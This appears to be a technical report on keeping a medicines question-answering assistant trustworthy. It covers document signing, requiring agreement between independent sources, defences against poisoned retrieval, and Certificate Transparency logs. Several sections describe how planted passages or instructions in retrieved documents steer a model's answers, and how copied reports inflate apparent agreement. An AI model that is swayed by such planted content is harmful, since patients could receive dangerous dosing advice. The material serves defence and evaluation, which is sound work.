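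Whatever the format, the hash covers the whole document, but the model receives only a few passages. Nobody can verify the signature from those passages alone, so the system has to attach the result of the signature check to each passage as a label. Current tools do this poorly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the databases commonly used for retrieval carry little information about trust. It recommends preserving provenance through every step, from loading a document to writing the answer.

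In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock. All four link answers to the sources they retrieved, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the collections that customers search. The model produces the citations, and nothing binds them to the documents in a way that would reveal tampering. The documentation dated from 22 May 2026, so a vendor may have added something since.

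Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that their systems can detect changes when a developer sends it back. So they have the technical ability to sign data, but these signatures don't protect the documents the model read.

Several research proposals go further and attach proof of the sources to the answer. In *TrustRAG* (2026), a committee scores the credibility of documents, and blockchains store the scores. For each question, software finds relevant documents, checks their recorded scores against the chains, and stops if the scores do not match. It then ranks the documents by both relevance and credibility, and returns the answer with a package of proof that any user's software can check. *PAGR* (2026) proposes that a system accept an inferred fact only if it comes with a "witness", which is evidence that a machine can check against a stated policy. This resembles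 proof-carrying code, in which a computer runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

These proposals could show an auditor which documents the model was given for an answer and that nobody had changed them. They can't show that a credibility score is right. If TrustRAG's committee had given the hospital's methotrexate page a high score, the proof would confirm that score whether or not the page deserved it. Proof that the model received a document also doesn't show that the model reported it correctly.

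The health service can get much of the benefit without waiting for publishers or vendors. When a pharmacist approves a leaflet, software can compute a hash of each passage and store it with the source, version, signer and date of the check. The service signs the list of hashes with its own key, which it keeps off the server that holds the collection. Before a passage reaches the model, software recomputes its hash and compares it with the list. At five passages a question, 10,000 questions a day require 50,000 comparisons, which an ordinary server can do in seconds.

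This check would detect changes made to the collection after the pharmacist's review, but not errors that were already in a leaflet. It works only for a stored collection or for pages the service fetches itself. If the provider runs the search, a page the service fetches again afterwards may differ from the version the model read.

### What the assistant should do with each result

The table applies only if the service has recorded which of its 40 sources sign their documents and which keys they use. Every document must also fall within its source's scope.

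| Result of the check | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Signed, with the key recorded for that source | Use the document, but do not rank it above unsigned ones |
| Signed, with a key that the service has not recorded | Treat it as unsigned |
| Unsigned, from a source that does not sign | Use it if it came from the source's own site |
| Unsigned, from a source that signs everything | Hold it back and alert staff |
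| Invalid, because the file does not match its hash | Do not use it, and ask the publisher about possible tampering |
| Invalid, only because the certificate expired and there was no time-stamp | Keep using it if it matches a copy that the service verified earlier, and ask the source to sign it again |
| Revoked, because of theft, misuse or an unknown cause | Stop using everything signed with that key until a person has confirmed each document with the publisher |
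| Revoked, because the source changed to a new key | Keep documents whose trusted time-stamp is earlier than the change |
| Unknown, because the revocation check got no reply | Rely on the last known status for up to a day, then hold the document back |

The one-day limit in the last row is a judgement call. It lets the assistant work through a short outage, but it also gives an attacker who can block the check a day before the limit takes effect.

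When the assistant holds a document back, it can use the last copy that the service verified. This is nearly always safe for advice about travelling with injections, but riskier for doses. Suppose the regulator urgently halves a maximum dose while its signing system is down, so it publishes the alert unsigned. The assistant would hold back the alert and keep giving the old dose, because the old leaflet has a valid signature. An unsigned change to a dose or a warning should therefore make the assistant stop answering from the old leaflet as well, and send patients to a pharmacist until somebody at the health service has telephoned the regulator.

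## Requiring agreement between independent sources

The safeguards described so far protect least against mistakes by the regulator, which the medicines assistant trusts on almost every subject. A second source might reveal such a mistake. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a system accepts a claim only if at least *k* of the *n* sources authorized to vouch for it support it.

The value of *k* should depend on the harm a false claim could do. One source is enough for advice on carrying injections through an airport, or for a warning. A patient who gets a needless warning usually loses little by asking a pharmacist, but a missed warning can kill. Doses and statements that two medicines are safe together need at least two sources. Under the scopes in the earlier table, only the regulator can vouch for doses, so the health service would have to admit another source for them, such as a publisher's prescribing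 reference, purely as a check. If the two disagree, the assistant should send the patient to a pharmacist.

The agreement rule counts sources, not the passages a search tool returns, so four passages from one hospital count as one vote. A page that appears in several searches also counts only once. The same few pages kept appearing for the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Software must also count votes separately for each claim, because two sources may agree that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin while only one of them calls paracetamol a safe substitute.

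### The gain in accuracy and the loss in coverage

Suppose, for illustration, that three sources cover each question and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. An assistant that relied on one source would answer about 100 of every 10,000 questions wrongly. If the sources make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about three in 10,000.

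Now suppose that a tenth of each source's mistakes are common-cause failures that make all three wrong at once, such as an error in a database they all copy. The chance of a shared mistake is then 0.1 per cent, and each source has a 0.9 per cent chance of making one of its own. The chance that at least two are wrong becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³), or about 0.12 per cent. The number of affected questions rises fourfold, to 12 a day. If half the mistakes were shared, it would be 51 a day.

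Requiring agreement also reduces coverage. If three sources each cover 80 per cent of questions, independently of one another, 99.2 per cent of questions are covered by at least one source, but only 89.6 per cent by at least two.

| Sources that must agree | Questions that enough sources cover | Chance that enough sources are wrong, if mistakes are independent | Chance that enough sources are wrong, if a tenth of mistakes are shared |
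|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 2.97% | 2.77% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The last two columns apply to questions that all three sources cover. Accepting any claim made by at least one of the three sources is worse than relying on a single source, because each extra source can add its own errors. Requiring two sources to agree means 960 fewer answers a day but removes most of the errors. Requiring all three to agree loses another 3,840 answers and, if the sources share some mistakes, hardly reduces the errors further, because agreement can't catch a mistake that every source makes. The service would do better to replace one of the three with a source that fails for different reasons.

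The gap between independent and shared mistakes is probably wider than these figures suggest. Two hospitals that each mistype a dose will rarely mistype it the same way, so neither wrong dose gets two votes and the assistant gives no answer. Sources that copied the same mistake agree on it, so it gets two votes.

The coverage figures are also rough, because all three sources probably cover common medicines and all three may lack a rare one. If they covered exactly the same 80 per cent of questions, the system would answer 80 per cent whether it required agreement or accepted an answer from any one source.

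### Checking one site from several places

Certificate authorities already use a *k*-of-*n* rule when they check who controls a domain, for instance by looking for a random value on the site. Networks learn where to send traffic from other networks' announcements, so an attacker can announce a false route that sends traffic from part of the internet to the attacker's machine. If the authority's computers are in that part, they find the random value on the attacker's machine, and the attacker gets a valid certificate for the domain. Attackers have obtained fraudulent certificates this way, according to SecurityWeek's *New Issuance Requirements Improve HTTPS Certificate Validation*.

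False routes often reach only some networks, so a check from elsewhere may still reach the real server. In a ballot, CA/Browser Forum (2024) therefore required certificate authorities to check domain control and CAA records from several places before issuing a certificate, a rule called multi-perspective issuance corroboration. Each authority has a primary location and several remote ones, at least 500 kilometres apart.

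According to SwissSign, a Swiss certificate authority, the minimum number of remote locations was two from 15 September 2025 and three from 15 March 2026. It rose to four on 15 June and will rise to five on 15 December. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), one remote location may fail to confirm the result if there are two to five, and two may fail if there are six or more. From 15 December, an authority with five remote locations will therefore need four of them to agree with its primary one. Since March, the locations that agree have also had to span at least two of the world's five internet registry regions.

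An authority that fails to reach a quorum may retry any number of times, but under the rule's text, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, it may not reuse confirmations from earlier attempts. It therefore cannot combine partial results from several failed checks into a quorum.

Several locations give several routes to the same server. If an intruder controls the hospital's site, or the account that manages its domain name, every location will see the same false result. The health service could fetch pages from several places to catch diverted traffic, or a site that shows different text to different visitors, but the hospital would still have only one vote. The 500-kilometre rule is a useful model in another way. It doesn't leave authorities to decide for themselves whether two locations are independent, and instead sets a distance that an auditor can measure. (Browsers' insistence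 that a certificate appear in more than one public log similarly avoids relying on a single party.)

### Answering from each passage separately

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved text, ordinarily puts all the passages into the model's context together, so one planted passage can affect how the model treats the others. To avoid this, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model first answers from each passage alone. Software then counts how many of the answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

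Each bad passage can add at most one to the count of any keyword, so for some questions it is possible to prove that the final answer will be right whatever the attacker writes. For example, if "weekly" leads "daily" by four votes, an attacker who adds three passages cannot overturn the result. With one bad passage in ten, such a proof was possible for 38 per cent of a set of questions about recent news. Accuracy without an attack was 71 per cent, against 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. But the method needs useful honest passages to outnumber bad ones, and no answers could be guaranteed when five of the ten were bad. Reducing longer answers to keywords also loses a lot of information.

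Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, kept the separate answers but dropped the keywords. Their method has five steps.

1. A search returns ten documents, ranked from most to least reliable.
2. The model answers the question from each document alone. Documents that lead it to reply "I don't know" drop out.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. Ten documents make 45 pairs.
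4. Software finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
5. The model writes the final answer from the full text of the documents in that group.

Suppose eight of the ten documents cover how often to take methotrexate for arthritis. Seven say weekly and one says daily. The daily answer contradicts the other seven, which form the largest group, so the model writes its final answer without the dangerous page.

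If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would select exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half were bad. Shen and colleagues prove that with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a bad document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are bad and the checker's error rates are low enough. The proof requires a large number of documents, so it provides little assurance for a set of ten. The checker they used was right about 91 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs and 70 per cent on deliberately difficult ones.

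The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about recent news when the researchers planted instructions to the model in one document out of ten.

| Method | No attack | Attack in the top-ranked document | Attack in the lowest-ranked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The difference was larger with weaker models. With Mistral-7B, an attack in the lowest-ranked document cut ordinary retrieval's accuracy from 64 to 12 per cent and ReliabilityRAG's from 70 to 60 per cent.

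The proof also assumes that a bad document leads to an answer that contradicts the good ones. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to replace one answer with another, but a planted page could instead give the correct methotrexate dose and add that patients should take a certain supplement with it. No other page would mention the supplement, so none would contradict the advice, and the planted page could join the largest group. A *k*-of-*n* rule would reject the advice because only one source gives it. For doses and safety claims, the health service should therefore require that other sources support a claim, not just that none contradict it.

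*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question and one document at a time to a separate small model, measures how each document shifts that model's internal state, and discards the documents furthest from the centre of the group. This compares documents without generating an answer from each. The guarantee also requires fewer than half the documents to be bad. In tests using Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of search questions, with one poisoned document in ten, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 38 per cent of the time with ordinary retrieval, 6 per cent with RobustRAG and 3 per cent with RAGSentinel. In tests on Mistral-7B with two poisoned documents, the rate for RAGSentinel stayed below 14 per cent on all three question sets. With four or more, the attacker's answer appeared more often than the right one.

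On questions that need facts from several documents, the RAGSentinel defence lowered Llama's accuracy from 76 to 61 per cent without an attack, and raised it from 43 to 60 per cent under one. At those rates, it would increase the total number of correct answers only if attackers had poisoned almost half the questions. On simpler questions with Mistral-7B, the loss without an attack was only two points. A wrong answer chosen by an attacker is usually worse than an ordinary mistake, so a medicines service might accept some loss of accuracy, but it should first measure the loss on its own questions.

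All these methods count documents, and an attacker who has compromised one site may supply several of the ten. Before the vote, the service's software should combine or drop passages so that each source has one vote.

Even then, the pattern of agreement is ambiguous. RAGSentinel treats the tightest cluster of documents as the honest majority. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters, assuming that an attacker's documents resemble one another, but concedes that closely related honest documents can look the same as a coordinated attack. *ShieldRAG* (2026) tests each candidate answer against extra retrieved documents, excluding those that produced the answer, but the extra documents may be poisoned as well. Software cannot reliably tell consensus from coordination from the text alone. It also needs to know where each text came from, which research has neglected. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented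 Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 42 papers mainly about attacks that plant text in a collection before retrieval, and four mainly about defences that protect the collection itself.

### Copies that look like agreement

Much apparent agreement between sources is copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for overlapping runs of five words. At least 18.9 per cent were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample left out most of the articles in the collection it came from. The researchers classified 150 matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. Of these, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login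 pages.

The researchers then tested whether AI models recognise copies as a single source. They made up 80 false claims about invented people and showed each model either one news report of a claim or three identical reports under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three. For phi4 the figures were 21 and 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose only from 64 to 76 per cent with identical copies, but it accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording. These models are now old, but the study at least shows that a service should test whether a model counts copies as separate sources before letting it judge how many sources agree.

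Telling the models about the copying did not solve the problem. When a note explained that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, the two smaller models mostly ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones that it would often have accepted from a single report without a note. It treated the note as a reason for distrust instead of counting the three reports as one.

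Newer models make a similar mistake with medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as the main results and a later analysis of side effects. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of the migraine drug erenumab and asked which of two others came from a different trial. It answered correctly all ten times. But when they separately asked it to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation all five times. It made the same error on two other drug questions. In two later cases, giving the model the trials' identifiers and telling it to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none. These are only a few cases, but the remedy is easy to apply because most recent trials have a registration number that software can match.

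The health service should therefore group copies in software before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real articles. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from between 57 and 67 per cent to 9 per cent. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for one of the two models they tested and 10 for the other.

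Any copy that grouping misses counts as a new source. The five-word comparison caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints. If an attacker publishes ten such reprints, the chance that the comparison misses at least one, giving the attacker a second vote, is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. A rule that only counts sources therefore becomes easier to defeat as the attacker makes more copies.

The comparison caught none of the copies that AI models had reworded. Another test looks at the names, dates and figures in each text and treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40 per cent of these details are new. It caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had developed from a shared source, because journalists usually add details. In two-of-three voting, most such articles would pass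 as independent.

Counting dependent reports as separate evidence also makes a system overconfident. In simulations from *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) where 16 reports all derived from one piece of evidence, a method that treated the reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 40 per cent of the time. A method that traced the reports to their origin gave ranges that contained it 86 per cent of the time.

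### Testing whether two sources are independent

Comparing texts finds only some kinds of dependence. The health service needs a separate test for each thing that its 40 sources might share.

| What the sources share | How to test for it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A news agency or press release | Compare the texts for matching runs of five words, and look for an agency's credit line | Stories that somebody has reworded |
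| An owner or funder | Look up each publisher in company and charity registers, and read its accounts | Owners who hide behind other companies |
| An upstream database or study | Ask each publisher where its facts come from, match trial registration numbers, and see whether both pages change soon after the database does | Publishers that do not know their supplier's own source |
| A hosting firm or publishing software | Compare the sites' network addresses, domain records and page code | A contractor with passwords to both sites |
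| AI-written text | Ask for the publisher's policy, compare names and figures, and look for mistakes that common AI models make on the same question | Rewrites with invented details |

Software can check automatically whether agreeing sources are independent. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts a method from Islamic scholarship, in which scholars examine each person in the chain that passed down a saying. Its system counts agreement between chains only if they share no reporter, AI model family or upstream source. It gave no credit in any of the eight test cases where agreement should not have counted. Such a system depends on accurate records of who supplied what, which web pages rarely include.

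A more direct test is to look for shared mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist checks the same 1,000 claims in two sources and finds ten mistakes in each. If the sources were independent, the expected number of shared mistakes would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be only about 0.5 per cent. Two shared mistakes would be strong evidence of a common origin. The test is weaker at detecting mild dependence. If the sources shared a tenth of their mistakes, the pharmacist would expect to find about one shared mistake, but independent sources would also produce at least one about 10 per cent of the time.

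Whether dependence matters also varies with the kind of failure. Suppose a hospital copies its warfarin page from the regulator's leaflet every month. The copy can't reveal the regulator's mistakes, since it repeats them. But if an intruder changes the dose in the leaflet on the regulator's site, the hospital's page will still show the old dose until the next copy, and the service can detect the disagreement. A genuine change of dose would cause the same disagreement, so somebody has to ask the regulator whether the change is real. The service could count the hospital's page when checking for tampering, but not when checking whether the regulator is right.

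### Whether the model's own knowledge counts

A model might also use what it learned in training to reject a claim, even when every retrieved page supports it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery (Russia had shelled it).

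On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. When comparing them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories and Bing's did not. NPR published its results in August, and Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context.

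The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so they did not succeed just by avoiding bad sources. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that the signature count for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But the test cannot show that knowledge from training made the difference, because the chatbots could search the web and read fact-checks, and the stories were so recent that the models had probably learned little about them in training. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that retrieval still mattered a good deal.

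*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models relying only on their training scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at labelling claims as true or false. Giving models good, curated evidence improved their scores far more than using a better model did.

A model's memory is not independent of the sources either, because it comes largely from web pages, which may include the listed sites and the sites that copied them. The developer's choices and its home country's media also affect what a model will say. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

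Models that all read the same passages do not give independent votes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents that shared one feed of information accepted rumours more than half the time, even when they voted or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

Relying on a model's memory has a further drawback for medicines, because the model resists genuine updates as well as false claims. Metales and colleagues gave phi4 claims that contradicted facts it had learned. With no supporting report, it accepted 7 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the genuine updates. With three copies of a supporting report, it accepted 24 per cent of the false claims and 20 per cent of the genuine updates. If the regulator halves a maximum dose, a model that learned the old dose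 is likely to reject the new one.

The health service should therefore not count the model's memory toward agreement between sources, but should use it to flag possible errors. Before the assistant answers a question about a dose, the model can answer it without any sources, and software can compare that answer with the one based on sources. This would probably have caught the page that told arthritis patients to take methotrexate every day, because the weekly dose appears in many textbooks and warnings. It would not help with a medicine released after the model was trained.

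If a tenth of the 10,000 daily questions concerned doses, and the model flagged 5 per cent of the sourced answers as wrong, pharmacists would have 50 cases a day to check, or about four hours' work at five minutes each. Many of the flagged answers would come from the same few pages, which a pharmacist would need to review again only if their text changed.

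## Logging trust decisions so that outsiders can check them

The health service's staff choose sources, set scopes, approve leaflets and settle disagreements, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did this well or whether somebody has since altered the record. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that its intruder controlled, so investigators could not rely on them. That breach led engineers to build transparency logs, which are public, append-only records whose operators cannot change or delete entries without being noticed. Engineers first used them for website certificates, in Certificate Transparency, but the same technique can record changes to a list of medical sources.

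### How certificates get into public logs

Laurie, Langley and Kasper, then at Google, set out the design in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). The design adds several steps to issuing a certificate.

1. The certificate authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it on a website.
2. Each log checks that the signatures on the draft lead to a root it recognises, which keeps out spam. It returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
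3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its records.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the signatures on the promises and rejects a certificate that has too few.
6. Monitors read the logs and look for entries that should not be there, such as a certificate that the site's owner never ordered.

A log makes a false certificate visible, but it can't stop an authority from signing one. Somebody still has to notice the certificate and get the authority to revoke it. But an attacker who wants browsers to accept a false certificate has to publish it in a log.

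Chrome requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for one that lasts longer. At least two different organisations must run those logs, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Chrome once required one of the logs to be Google's. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* noted that dropping this rule meant Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure, at least in theory. Firefox requires similar numbers of promises (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*), but it recognises the logs on Chrome's list, so both browsers depend on Google's choice of logs.

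Chrome's check fails open if the browser has not received a fresh list of logs for 70 days. It then stops requiring promises, because it might otherwise reject good certificates from logs missing from its old list.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

A log's promise is only useful if somebody can check that it was kept. Downloading the whole log would be impractical, so each log arranges its entries in a hash tree. It computes a hash of each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. With eight entries, A to H, the tree looks like this.

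```
                   A-H
              /           \
          A-D               E-H
         /    \            /    \
       AB      CD        EF      GH
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

The hash at the top depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes it. The log signs this hash together with the number of entries and the time to produce a signed tree head.

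Suppose a reader wants proof that entry C is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof made up of three 32-byte hashes, D, AB and E-H, 96 bytes in total. The reader hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get A-D, and combines that with E-H. If the final hash matches the signed tree head, C is in the log. To fake a match, someone would have to find different data that produces the same hash, which no known method can do.

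Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A billion entries need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed 1.54 billion entries in a single log, which was growing by about 428,000 an hour. Proofs for that log need up to 31 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has added entries without changing old ones. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log held six entries, A to F, and returns when it holds eight. The log sends three hashes, which cover A-D, EF and GH. Combining the A-D and EF hashes should give the old head. Combining the EF and GH hashes, then combining the A-D hash with the result, should give the new head. If both heads match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

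For years browsers checked the signature on a log's promise to record a certificate, but not whether the log had recorded it. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, designed a way for Chrome to check this too, using certificates its users encounter.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that uses that address for a service that translates web names into network addresses. Millions of devices use the service, and they reach it by number because they need it to look up names. If a device trusted Fina, an attacker who had a false certificate for the number and could divert the device's traffic could see which sites it asked for and send it to false ones. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox,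 Apple and Android did not.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists all 12 certificates that Fina issued for 1.1.1.1 without authorization. Fina revoked the first 33 minutes after issuing it and four others within five minutes of issue. The remaining seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days. On 6 November 2024 Fina revoked three old certificates within five minutes of one another, which suggests that someone there had noticed a problem, but it issued six more in 2025.

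Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the wrong address. The certificates also named a made-up company, TEST D.D., and several unregistered web domains. Fina said it had kept the private keys under its own control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates, though it could not have seen an attacker who intercepted traffic close to a victim.

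All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and provides a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains, yet it missed all twelve. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare's staff could not have reviewed every alert by hand because the company has so many names and certificates, and it had not built adequate filters. It had also not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy.

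Cloudflare then mishandled the warnings from outsiders. A post about a possible false certificate appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Early the next day somebody reported the problem through Cloudflare's security reporting programme, but staff misjudged that report and another on 3 September. Later that morning the team noticed a message on a public mailing list and declared an incident, about 31 hours after the first direct report. Microsoft told Cloudflare that evening that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last three on 4 September.

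Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not ask for proof of logging, so Fina's certificates would have worked just as well if Fina had never logged them. Fina's explanation seemed to treat publishing them as part of the error. A participant in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, pointed out that Mozilla's policy did not require logging. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, has logged all its public website certificates, including tests, since June 2026 because Chrome's root programme requires it. That rule could not have bound Fina, because Chrome did not accept Fina as an authority.

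Ryan Hurst argues on his blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) that the case is still a reason to improve logs. Without logs, many false certificates would have stayed hidden, and nobody knows how many attackers the logs deter. Hurst also warns that attackers can read the logs to find careless authorities, even ones as small as Fina, which had about 201 unexpired certificates.

### Removing routine certificates from the alerts

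Certificate alerts were mostly routine from the start. When Cloudflare launched its alert service in 2019, Solomon told customers in *Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring* to throw away alerts about ordinary renewals. Cloudflare-managed certificates can renew up to six times a year, and each renewal produced an alert. One customer who switched the service off wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

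In 2026 Cloudflare stopped sending alerts about certificates it had ordered itself. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that these certificates were hard to recognise in time because an entry can appear in a log before Cloudflare's ordering system has received the finished certificate. Cloudflare creates a new key pair for each order, and the public key stays the same from the first request to the final certificate, so the ordering system now records a hash of that key before it requests the certificate. The alert system hashes the public key in each log entry and sends an email only if it finds no match.

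The filter is hard to abuse because a certificate containing one of Cloudflare's public keys is useless without the matching private key. Fina's certificates would not have matched Cloudflare's keys, so the filter would not have hidden them. However, it would hide a certificate that an intruder ordered through Cloudflare's own system. The service now covers more than 650,000 domains. The filter will matter more by 2029, when the maximum life of a certificate falls to 47 days.

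### When a log fails

Logs fail fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
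| The log signed tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, an inconsistent entry or a stolen key | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the 23 failures was a security breach. Ayer blamed six on logs returning promises before adding the certificates, and thought this probably explained four others. Another six came from storing the log in an unsuitable database. In one case an operator had reused a real log's key for a test log, and two failures came from cosmic rays.

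Three of DigiCert's logs failed in March 2025. Google warned the company on 17 March that certificates were missing their deadlines. The database behind one log, Nessie 2025, could not keep up, and DigiCert found entries that had never reached the tree. Its monitoring software had been sending warnings about that log since 20 March, but nobody acted until 31 March. In the thread *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the company attributed this to alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

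DigiCert warned that another of its logs, Yeti 2025, might fail too. Chrome's team hoped to keep it running until July, because closing it at once would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates that expired in the first half of the year. In July the log developed errors that nobody could repair. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced that promises Yeti made after 24 July would not count towards Chrome's rules. Websites whose certificates contained older promises did not have to do anything, as long as each certificate also had a promise from a log in good standing. Requiring several logs therefore protects websites as well as visitors, because one log can fail without taking sites offline.

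Software that relies on the list of logs can fail even when the logs work. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes how a misconfigured software library made Android apps crash as soon as people opened them. The crashes affected tens of millions of users of apps from McDonald's, UPS, several banks and others.

### The present logs and who runs them

Most of the older logs kept their entries in large databases. Aas (2025) reported in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's annual cloud bill for such logs was approaching seven figures. Each database held only six months of certificates but took up 7 to 10 terabytes. People trying to read a whole log could overload it, and limits on reading slowed the monitors.

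A newer design, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the tree in fixed files of 256 items each, which ordinary file storage can serve cheaply. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before returning its promise, rather than up to a day later. Chrome requires logs of this kind to add entries within a minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. For a while, Chrome also required each certificate to have a promise from an old-style log, in case the new software failed. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition, and Chrome's current policy no longer contains it.

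Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt all run logs, as do smaller operators such as Geomys and IPng. Let's Encrypt now uses only the new design for its own logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 analysis of which logs certificate authorities use, found that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly, while most others relied on Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

Different operators may also run the same software. Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, found that most of the new logs used one of two packages, Sunlight or TesseraCT. A serious bug in either could break several companies' logs at once, and Chrome's rule about separate operators would not prevent this. Cloudflare wrote its own software, but in July 2025 a bug left files missing from its new logs. Cloudflare's monitor recorded the fault but alerted no one, as an engineer admitted in *Cloudflare Raio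 and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025).

### Stopping a log from showing different versions

A consistency proof shows a reader that the log has only grown since their last visit, but not that other readers see the same log. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the log's key, could keep two trees and show victims one that contains a false certificate and monitors one that doesn't. Each group would still receive valid consistency proofs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) concede in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which browsers have not adopted, that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

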